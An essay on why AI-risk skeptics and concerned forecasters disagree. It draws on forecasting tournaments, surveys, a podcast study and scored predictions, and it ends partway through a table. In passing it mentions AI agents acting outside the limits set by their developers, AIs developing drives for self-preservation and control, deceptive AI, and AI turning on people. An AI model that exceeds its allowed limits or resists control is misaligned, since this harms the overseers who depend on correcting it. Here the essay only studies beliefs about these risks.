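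Both groups also mixed the two kinds of reasoning more than their descriptions of themselves suggested. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, which can serve as a reference class. One concerned participant lowered their risk estimate during the project after learning more about how often such extinctions had happened. The skeptics argued from mechanisms when they discussed what an AI would want. Dean claimed that a deceptive AI would waste resources on deception and so perform worse than an honest one. Ash compared a hostile AI to a predator, which attacks cautiously because violence uses up resources and is risky.

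The skeptics' favorite argument combined first-principles and reference-class reasoning. They said that extinction would require a long series of specific events, and that such series rarely happen. Working out the events takes a model of how AI could cause extinction, while the doubt that they would all happen comes from experience with other predictions.

The groups differed more sharply over whom to trust. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves (superforecasters for the skeptics, alignment researchers for the concerned group) would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all if those researchers became less worried. "They seem to think very differently to me," Gus wrote.

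Because of this, learning whether alignment researchers had become less worried would probably push the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if they had and to 33.8% if they hadn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both think the researchers will probably stay worried, their expected disagreement grows by about 10%. The organizers thought participants would treat a change of mind by people whose judgment they trusted as a sign of new evidence that would probably persuade them too, rather than deferring to those people. The answers show that each side distrusts the other's judgment, but that distrust could come from different reasoning styles or from belonging to different communities.

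### A solution that would not reassure the skeptics

The clearest contrast in the project concerned a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would produce one and most people who had thought carefully about it would agree that it should work. If this happened, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.10%. Rosenberg and colleagues saw this as an example of how much more weight the concerned group gave to theory and alignment experts.

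The skeptics' low starting point could be another reason their estimate didn't move, but it doesn't fully explain it. An estimate of 0.10% has little room to fall, and a person making a ten-minute forecast may not bother to adjust it, which is called a floor effect. To match the concerned group's fall in proportion, the skeptics would have had to go down to 0.008%. But they could have moved part of the way. The median skeptic would halve the estimate, to 0.05%, if investment in AI collapsed, and several skeptics gave far lower figures to begin with.

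The kinds of harm the skeptics feared may explain more. An alignment solution would make AI do what people intend, but it wouldn't stop people from intending harm. In the survey of long-term outcomes, the median skeptic put the chance of extinction through misuse at 0.03%, equal to the accidental and intentional kinds combined. A skeptic with those estimates could fully accept the solution and still expect half of the original risk to remain. For the concerned group, misuse was only about 3% of the total, so a solution would remove almost all the risk they feared.

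The wording also leaves it to a panel chosen by the concerned group to decide whether the solution counts. A skeptic who respects theory but not that panel would have good reason to ignore its verdict. A better test would be an independent proof that alignment is impossible. The skeptics' estimates have plenty of room to rise, so if they stayed at 0.10% after such a proof, distrust of theory would be a much more likely explanation.

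The question about METR avoids the floor effect because a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the skeptics' median estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the skeptics wanted to see dangers demonstrated before they would believe the theory. That is reasonable, but demonstrations ought to persuade almost anyone more than theory does. To find a difference in reasoning style, researchers would need to give both groups an argument and a demonstration that supported the same conclusion equally strongly.

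### What the project left open

"We do not know why the two groups disagree about these bigger questions," Rosenberg and colleagues wrote. They suggested that knowledge of AI, training, personality and social incentives might all contribute. They also wanted to know whether the groups would differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments in other debates. That would be the most important test of the common-cause hypothesis, but the project didn't include it. The participants' remarks about evidence all came up while they were arguing about AI.

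The organizers acknowledged other weaknesses. Nobody knows whether people can accurately predict how they would react to future events, and there are signs that these participants could not. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their risk estimates, yet three lowered their estimates within two months because of political attention to AI. The concerned group also spent ten minutes considering whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The median risk estimate they expected to hold if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below where they had started. With 11 people in each group, many of the differences between cruxes could also be due to chance.

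Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version of the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. No later survey of the same 22 people appears to have been published, so it isn't known whether the skeptics have changed their predicted dates or risk estimates since 2023.

Events since then bear on some of the cruxes. AI has improved greatly at coding and mathematics, but the median skeptic had said neither would matter, and the concerned group had expected both to matter little. There is still no solution to alignment that most experts accept. The question about METR is more relevant, because AI agents have sometimes acted outside the limits their developers set. But that question requires evaluators to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, and it stays open until the end of 2030.

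Even a finding that AI had the three abilities might not settle much. James had warned that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely", and that people would respond by improving their safeguards. Some concerned participants agreed about the safeguards and said they would be slightly reassured that testers had caught the problem in time. Others would be more worried, because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought.

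## Could something other than style explain the pattern?

The skeptics and the concerned group weighed theories against track records differently, but they also had different beliefs about what AI is, belonged to different communities and may have had different temperaments. Any of these other differences could lead one group to expect AI to take over sooner and to think it more dangerous, even if both groups reasoned alike about everything else.

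### Tool or agent

One such belief concerns whether advanced AI will be a tool or an agent with goals of its own. Severin Field asked about this in the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

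The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought future AIs would have no drives of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. In the second, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters overlap a good deal. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

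The belief that AI will remain a tool fits the skeptics' answers in the 2023 collaboration rather well. Someone who holds it can give an early date for powerful AI, a very late date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world, and a low risk, as the skeptics did. A general trust in track records fits less well, because it should probably have made them doubt that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work this century.

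However, Field's survey can't confirm that the belief affects timelines. Field asked people when humanity *should* build AGI, not when they expected it to be built. Those who saw AI as a tool wanted AGI sooner, so mistaking these preferences for predictions would make short timelines appear to go with low risk. Only one statement in the survey touched on expected dates: "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreement with it (42%) correlated strongly with other beliefs, but the statement combines a date with a judgment about whether to worry. A worried person would reject it whether they expected AGI in five years or 50.

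Ignorance of the arguments is a weaker explanation. Field asked how well people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will seek things like their own survival. Of those who knew it, 29% expected AIs to remain tools, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with the term correlated only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which is about 5% of the variation. Field also had each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random. They included an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of the texts. However, only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and they read for only a few minutes, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

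The tool and agent beliefs might come from a reasoning style. Field compares his clusters to a distinction by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between engineering and philosophy approaches. People who take the engineering approach work upward from problems in existing systems. Those who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible today. Someone who takes the philosophy approach will find it easier to imagine AI as an agent, because the AI they have in mind doesn't exist yet.

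A few respondents stated general principles about evidence. One, objecting to the text they had read, wrote that trends "cannot be used to predict the future", because otherwise the respondent would be rich from the stock market. The same person then argued that if Moore's law continued forever, transistors would have to become smaller than physics allows. The first argument sounds like a style, since it covers markets as well as AI, but in the second a skeptic uses first principles to reject a trend, which is not how Martin reasons.

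### What guests said on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025, revised September 2026) studied how people argue about AI at length, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long interview show. They had language models break each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises, and sort the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. The researchers then compared every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and looked for premises on which the two sides contradicted each other.

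Of the root disagreements about extinction, 40% were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and only 11% about values. Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures exceed what anyone foresees.

Belief about whether abilities emerge as models grow is a good candidate for a common cause of timeline and risk estimates. If engineers have to design each new ability, progress will be slow and the results will be manageable. If abilities emerge with scale, they could arrive early and surprise everyone. But the study compared guests' arguments, not their timelines, so it offers no direct evidence that guests who believed in emergence also had shorter timelines.

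It does contain some evidence for a more direct route. Ten of the optimistic arguments, each from a different speaker, relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. These speakers treated a late date as a reason to think the risk is low. Six arguments relied on the claim that people design AI, so it would lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

Koçak and colleagues found that within each topic, pessimists and optimists used a similar mix of causal premises and facts. If pessimists reasoned from mechanisms and optimists from track records, pessimists would probably use more causal premises and optimists more facts. The finding is only weak evidence against reasoning style as an explanation, however, because the study's categories don't separate the two styles. Koçak and colleagues classify both "No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs" and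 "formal verification never reaches complete certainty" as facts, though only the first describes a track record.

Both premises belong to the argument of the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, though he left the first unstated and the models supplied it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, so one of the most pessimistic people in the debate seems to rely partly on a reference class. Yann LeCun, near the other extreme, also mixes styles. He said that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, but he also described a mechanism, in which people's own AI assistants will screen out manipulative messages from other AIs much as a spam filter does.

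Koçak and colleagues point out that the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that led them to their opinions. Their use of language models is a smaller worry. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the later comparison of arguments.

### Does precedent still apply?

The podcast's guests also disagreed about jobs, a dispute that Koçak and colleagues describe as continuity versus rupture. Optimists relied on history, saying in 18 arguments that automating routine tasks moves people into higher-level work and in ten that new jobs have made up for lost ones. Some pessimists feared that a few people would collect most of the gains. Others argued that AI automates thinking itself, so new jobs will not emerge as they did in the past.

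Whether a person thinks precedent still applies to AI depends partly on how likely they think it is that the process behind the past record has changed, which is a belief about AI. It also depends on how sure they need to be of that change before they set the record aside, which is a matter of reasoning style. Everyone will set a record aside if they are sure enough. For example, once a town has built a dam upstream, nobody predicts next year's floods from the past century's floods alone.

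Suppose Ruth stops relying on a historical record once she is 60% sure that it no longer applies, while Martin has to be 95% sure. If both are 80% sure that AI breaks the old pattern of job creation, Ruth will drop the pattern and Martin will keep it, purely because of their different styles. Now suppose that both have to be 80% sure, but Ruth is 90% sure that AI breaks the pattern and Martin only 50%. They will disagree in the same way, but because they have different beliefs about AI. Someone hearing them on a podcast would not be able to tell which case it was. The same ambiguity arises when forecasters blend the predictions from the record and the argument instead of choosing one, because they still have to decide how much the argument should count against the record.

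The premise that precedent has stopped applying is therefore partly a belief about AI and partly a style of reasoning, and we can't tell from the podcast how much of each. One partial check would be to compare what the same guests said about jobs and about extinction. If trusting precedent is a habit, guests who relied on it for jobs should also have relied on it for extinction. But a belief that AI is like earlier technologies would produce the same consistency, because both subjects concern AI.

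### General pessimism

A pessimist should give high estimates for every kind of harm, including harms unrelated to AI. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reports signs of this in the 2022 tournament. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, a natural event such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the third who worried least.

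Reasoning style doesn't predict this fourteenfold difference. Natural disasters have a long record that everyone can consult, and no new mechanism has made asteroids more dangerous, so people of both styles should have reached similar estimates. A belief about AI can't explain the difference either, though it might explain why people who fear AI also fear engineered pandemics, which AI could make easier to start.

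A general tendency that multiplied all of a person's risk estimates by 14 would account for a good part of the disagreement about AI. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the skeptics', and dividing by 14 leaves a factor of about 12. The comparison is rough because the factors of 14 and 170 come from mostly different people.

Some people may give higher probabilities for both asteroid and AI catastrophes because they avoid writing very small numbers, not because they are pessimistic. Researchers could check by asking about unlikely *good* events, such as a single drug that cures every cancer by 2030. A pessimist would give that a tiny probability, but someone who avoids small numbers would give a higher one. A belief that civilization is fragile could also raise estimates of both kinds of risk. An eruption would kill far more people if harvests and governments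 failed easily, and an AI accident might too.

Pessimism also explains risk estimates much better than timelines. A pessimist has no reason to expect AGI early unless they regard its arrival as bad news. And the skeptics in the collaboration were more pessimistic than the concerned group about people misusing AI, giving a higher chance that this would cause a large fall in well-being.

Clancy concludes that the experts are probably too pessimistic, rather than the superforecasters too optimistic. One of his reasons is that pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophes. Another is that people in forecasting tournaments get feedback that corrects excessive optimism, while experts may never get such feedback on their pessimism. But for rare disasters this correction must be weak. A forecaster who gives 0.01% to events that really have a 0.14% chance would have to answer about 700 such questions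 before expecting to see one happen.

### Whom people know and trust

People may also adopt their timeline and risk estimates together from those around them. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited the participants who were concerned about AI risk through their funder's staff and the wider effective altruism community. If community membership explains the pattern, a person who changes jobs and friends should change both estimates but still reason about other subjects, such as medicine or bridges, as before. No published study appears to have followed people through such a change.

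Each camp in the collaboration trusted its own authorities. News that superforecasters had become worried had 1.15% of the maximum value of information for the median skeptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. News that alignment researchers had become much less worried had 2.43% for the median concerned participant and 0% for the median skeptic. We would expect this pattern if people take their opinions from their community, but also if they trust whoever reasons as they do.

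The same difficulty affects Field's survey, because most of his safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. They averaged 1.57 on the five-point scale when asked whether people overstate the catastrophic risks, while academics averaged 3.27. The gap is wide, but safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. Every average he reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

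The tournament offers some evidence that community doesn't fully explain the risk estimates. Reciprocal scoring required participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this badly gave much higher risks. By Clancy's account, superforecasters in the best fifth put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and those in the worst fifth put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Experts gave roughly three to five times the estimate of superforecasters who were equally good at predicting others, but the worst fifth gave 18 times the estimate of the best fifth among superforecasters and 29 times among experts. Being an expert or a superforecaster therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained. Smaller circles of friends within each group could still explain some of it, and the worst predictors may include people who weren't trying very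 hard.

A community can also teach a reasoning style. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration suggested that academic philosophy makes people wary of long arguments, because philosophers see so many persuasive ones fail to convince their colleagues. People on LessWrong take arguments just as seriously, the reader wrote, but have reached agreement on some large questions, which might make them more hopeful about what argument can achieve. The reader admitted that the agreement could instead mean that LessWrong attracts similar personalities. If the suggestion is right, style still links the timeline and risk estimates, and people learned that style from their community. People who learned it on LessWrong should then trust long arguments about drugs and bridges too, while people who had only picked up the community's conclusions about AI would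 not.

The same reader raised the question of motive. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from one in 1,000 to 2 or 3%. A wish to matter could affect the researchers' estimates of timelines as well as risk, because their work is most important if AI is both near and dangerous. The reader accepted that superforecasters might be biased too. Such motives are hard to test, and either side can easily attribute them to the other.

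### Personality

Rosenberg and colleagues had the impression that the two groups differed in personality. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they note that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, which suggests the skeptics may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience, a trait that includes curiosity about unusual ideas. These are informal observations of 22 people rather than results of personality tests.

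The skeptics' diligence may have other causes. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, who take forecasting seriously enough to have built a track record, and the organizers had given the skeptics extra reading. There is also no obvious reason why diligence would lead someone to think AI is distant or harmless.

Openness is more plausible, because a person who enjoys strange ideas may find it easier to believe both in early AGI and in human extinction. Such a person should also accept other strange ideas about AI. One such idea in Field's survey was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. 57% of respondents agreed, but their answers had little correlation with their other beliefs, including those about risk. This is some evidence that openness doesn't explain the pattern. It is also some evidence that a general prior against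 strange conclusions doesn't explain it, though that prior otherwise looks like the most promising part of reasoning style. It isn't strong evidence in either case, because a cautious person can readily agree that some future AI *may* matter morally.

Personality could also affect the estimates through reasoning style. If openness makes people trust theoretical arguments, and that trust shapes both their timeline and risk estimates, personality test scores would predict the estimates and the common-cause hypothesis would still be true.

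### When the conclusion comes first

People's conclusions might also influence how they argue, rather than the reverse. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader of their summary thought this was to be expected. Nobody has built AGI, no technology has wiped out humanity, and no supply chain has run without people. A skeptic can simply point to this record, but anyone who predicts a break with it needs a theory of why the future will differ from the past. Reliance on theory could then be a "structural side effect" of the conclusion rather than a preference for theory.

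The podcast offers modest support for this. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average, optimistic ones on 5.47 and neutral ones on 5.33. The difference remained when Koçak and colleagues controlled for topic, date, and the speaker's profession and gender. They suggest that pessimists may have "felt compelled" to argue at greater length. But the gap between pessimists and optimists is less than half a premise, and it would also appear if pessimists simply preferred long arguments.

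This objection weakens the evidence for style, but it isn't a full alternative because it doesn't explain why the people who argue from theory and give high risk estimates also expect AI early. It also applies to the arguments people give, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. For example, Ruth could have started to worry because many species died out after humans arrived, and worked out a mechanism only after Martin challenged the comparison.

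One reply was that the objection doesn't help the concerned group much, since long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever leads people to make them. That may be true, but the accuracy of long arguments doesn't show whether people came to trust them before or after reaching the conclusion.

Another reader said the concerned group might be guilty of special pleading. In this reader's view, their trust in long arguments shouldn't be called a difference in worldview until someone has checked whether they apply it to most questions or only to AI. If only to AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Wesley, the concerned participant who found reference classes less useful than usual for AI, is open to this charge. But if Wesley sets reference classes aside whenever an event has no close precedent, AI is just one application of a general rule.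 The skeptics need to meet the same standard, because a forecaster who rejects theories about what an AI would want but accepts a theory about why people in remote places would survive is also choosing when to trust theory.

Both objections can be tested by checking whether these people reason the same way about other subjects. To test the structural explanation, researchers could pick a subject nobody has strong views on, such as rents in an unfamiliar city, and randomly assign people to argue that the past pattern will continue or that it will break. If superforecasters also turn to theory when assigned to defend a break, we can infer little about people from their use of theoretical arguments.

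Everyone could then answer questions for which an argument and the historical record support different answers, before they have a position to defend. If the concerned group still followed the arguments more often than the skeptics did, that would be good evidence of a reasoning style. Some of the questions should concern unprecedented events other than AI, such as cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. If the concerned group also abandoned reference classes for those events, special pleading would be an unlikely explanation. If they did so only for AI, the cause would be either special pleading or a sincere belief that AI is unique, and this test could not distinguish between the two.

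### Which rivals the evidence can separate from style

| Rival explanation | What it predicts that style does not | Evidence so far | Does the evidence separate it from style? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is a tool or an agent | An early date for powerful AI can go with a low risk | The skeptics' answers fit, but Field did not ask for expected dates | Partly, though style may shape the belief |
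| Belief that precedent no longer applies to AI | People weigh records alike on other subjects | Podcast arguments about jobs | No |
| General pessimism | High estimates even for natural disasters | A fourteenfold difference in the tournament | Yes for part of the risk estimates, but not for timelines |
| Community and selection | Both estimates change when a person's circle does | Each camp trusts its own authorities, but estimates vary widely within groups | No |
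| Personality | Openness brings belief in other strange ideas | Impressions of 22 people, and little correlation with views on AI welfare | No |
| The conclusion determines the argument | Anyone who predicts a break with precedent argues from theory | Pessimists' slightly longer arguments on the podcast | No |

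## Which way of reasoning has forecast AI better, and does the record carry over to risk?

We can compare people's forecasts with what happened even without knowing why they reason as they do. If one way of reasoning has produced much better forecasts of AI progress than the other, that may be a reason to trust the risk estimates it leads to. Nobody appears to have scored forecasters by reasoning style, so the comparison has to use substitutes, such as simple base-rate rules, specialists who know how things work in their field, and superforecasters, who rely on base rates more than most people do.

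### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and Tetlock's earlier research on political experts covered one to five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) recall in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that those experts struggled to beat people from other fields. On changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, they also struggled to beat a rule that projected the base rate forward. Everyone's accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead.

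Longer forecasts that anyone can score are rare. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1975 forecast that a system of relay satellites would handle data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. To score it, someone has to decide how much of the system must reach that speed, and how often.

Tetlock had asked a few long-range questions with clearer answers. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar set, along with 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The last forecasts resolved in 2022. The answer was yes for about 12% of the 25-year questions on nuclear weapons, because of Pakistan, North Korea and India, and for 23% of those on borders.

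Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the experts scored 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On borders, the experts had no advantage, scoring 0.097 while the other forecasters scored 0.092.

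The most relevant comparison is with a rule that gave every country the base rate for the period. This rule had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that Tetlock and his colleagues could calculate only in 2022. The nuclear experts still beat it by wide margins over 10 and 25 years, and both experts and non-experts beat it on borders. When the nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't simply giving high probabilities more often. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) reports that this kind of advantage held across the whole range of probabilities.

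A rule that gives Japan and Pakistan the same probability ignores much of what experts know, such as which governments want a bomb and which have the equipment. The result is therefore evidence against using one frequency for every case. It is weaker evidence for first-principles reasoning, because the experts may have used a narrower reference class, comparing each country with earlier ones that had run weapons programs.

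The study was also small. Only four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they acknowledge that the period was calm.

### How far forecasters underestimated AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Four of these 38 were about AI capabilities. Three covered tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY), and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

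| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although they also underestimated the pace of progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

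The experts lost their lead partly because they had been too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would do well on AI and badly on hydrogen without understanding either, so the experts' success on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology.

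Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two rules that require almost no judgment. One was to predict no change, and the other was to extend the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

Jacob Steinhardt's smaller contest, which collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, gives some idea of how forecasters respond to being wrong. At first, both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters expected far too little progress. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The superforecasters may have given too much weight to the longer record of slow progress, or the researchers may have read more of the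 latest papers.

Experts have continued to underestimate progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions that members of the institute's standing panel made in late 2025 about AI scores on a hard set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so this apparent error of about four years rests on a difference of about three problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the median forecast for 2026 implied about two.

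By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the same panel, conducted between April 20 and May 11, that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster answered 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did, and gave a slightly earlier date for AGI (2047 against 2050).

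If superforecasters still rely on base rates as much as they did in 2022, then people can prefer base rates without forecasting late dates. Superforecasters may have kept their method and added several years of new data. Those who had answered nine months earlier had since raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts had. This shows that they can respond to evidence about AI, though their method had left them with more to correct than the experts in 2022.

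### Trends have done better than long arguments

People with early timelines can point to some accurate forecasts, but they often made these by extending a curve, which people with either style of reasoning can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the answers of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals reached through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The survey was open around the end of 2024, and these were its forecasts for the end of 2025.

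| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
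| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Cybench was the technical test that forecasters predicted least accurately. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI suspects that some of them reasoned about how hard the test was, or why companies might hide high scores, instead of extending the trend. Their arguments sounded sensible, but extending the trend would have produced a more accurate forecast.

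Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the survey than those who expected them later, though the difference was not significant. A plausible reason, offered by Epoch AI, is that people can agree about future test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects AGI relatively early, thinks the scores track progress toward AGI much more closely than Ege Erdil thinks they do. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, and even a perfect forecast of next year's scores wouldn't show which of them is right.

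Forecasts from long arguments have a weaker record. Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding, then speed up the rest of AI research, and become superintelligent during 2027. Each stage depends on the one before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's own review from early 2026, found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace.

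OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The authors also concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. That error matters most because the scenario relies on this acceleration to get from good coding assistants to superintelligence.

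The 65% figure is rough, and the authors graded their own predictions. They averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but they thought that was a worse summary because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Their result for coding tasks depends on which of two curves they use, because the graph they had published contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central forecast from their model.

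Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. They knew that such a detailed scenario would be wrong somewhere, but slower progress is also some evidence against what Kokotajlo believed at the time. If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is still far earlier than most other forecasters expect.

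In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo described how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises him for getting nearly everything right. Two of his misses were events that came sooner than he expected: American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. But people went back to his essay because it had turned out well, and other bold forecasts have done badly. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also lists a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an AI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

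Long arguments can also produce dates that are too late. Cotra's 2020 model seems to have done this for transformative AI because she underestimated progress in algorithms. The overall structure of both her model and *AI 2027* may be sound, but an error in a single quantity shifted each forecast's dates by years. People who extend a measured curve have fewer quantities to get wrong.

### From faster progress to higher risk

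Suppose Nadia, a newcomer to the debate, can't decide which style to trust. She gives even odds that first-principles reasoning is the reliable one, in which case she would accept the concerned group's final median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Otherwise she would accept the skeptics' 0.12%. Her blended estimate is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% = 10.06%

Nadia then learns that AI has advanced much faster than most people expected. She judges this six times as likely if first-principles reasoning is the reliable style as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by six, so even odds become 6 to 1, and the weight on first-principles reasoning rises from 50% to 6/7, or about 86%. Her estimate becomes

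6/7 × 20% + 1/7 × 0.12% = 17.2%

She has learned nothing about whether AI will turn on people, and her risk estimate has risen by seven percentage points.

The tournament gives a rough check on the factor of six. For each of the four AI results, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, Nadia could multiply these ratios and get about 65. But the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models lay behind all four, so the combined factor may be little more than one typical ratio, about three. The factor of six falls between these two figures.

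A factor of six is still generous, because the experts did not all reason from first principles, and they did no better than the superforecasters on the whole set of questions. Skeptics who extend trends could also have predicted much of the progress. To isolate the value of first-principles reasoning, Nadia would need cases where it led to a different prediction from the trend. *AI 2027* predicted an acceleration beyond the trend, which came more slowly than it forecast. If she lowers the factor from six to two, her estimate rises only to 13.4%.

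### When predicting progress and predicting danger are separate skills

A more serious objection is that Nadia can learn little about who can predict an AI's goals from who has succeeded in extending a curve. Test scores arrive every few weeks, and a forecaster who gets them wrong can adjust. The argument for catastrophe also depends on what AI systems will want and whether people can stop them, neither of which a mathematics test measures. A LessWrong commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that its authors could grade their predictions about abilities, but that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

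Nadia can include this objection in her calculation. Let *a* be the chance that whichever style is better at predicting progress is also better at predicting risk. After the news of fast progress, the weight she should put on the first-principles risk estimate is

*a* × 6/7 + (1 − *a*) × 1/7

| Chance that the same style is better at both (*a*) | Weight on the 20% estimate | Blended risk |
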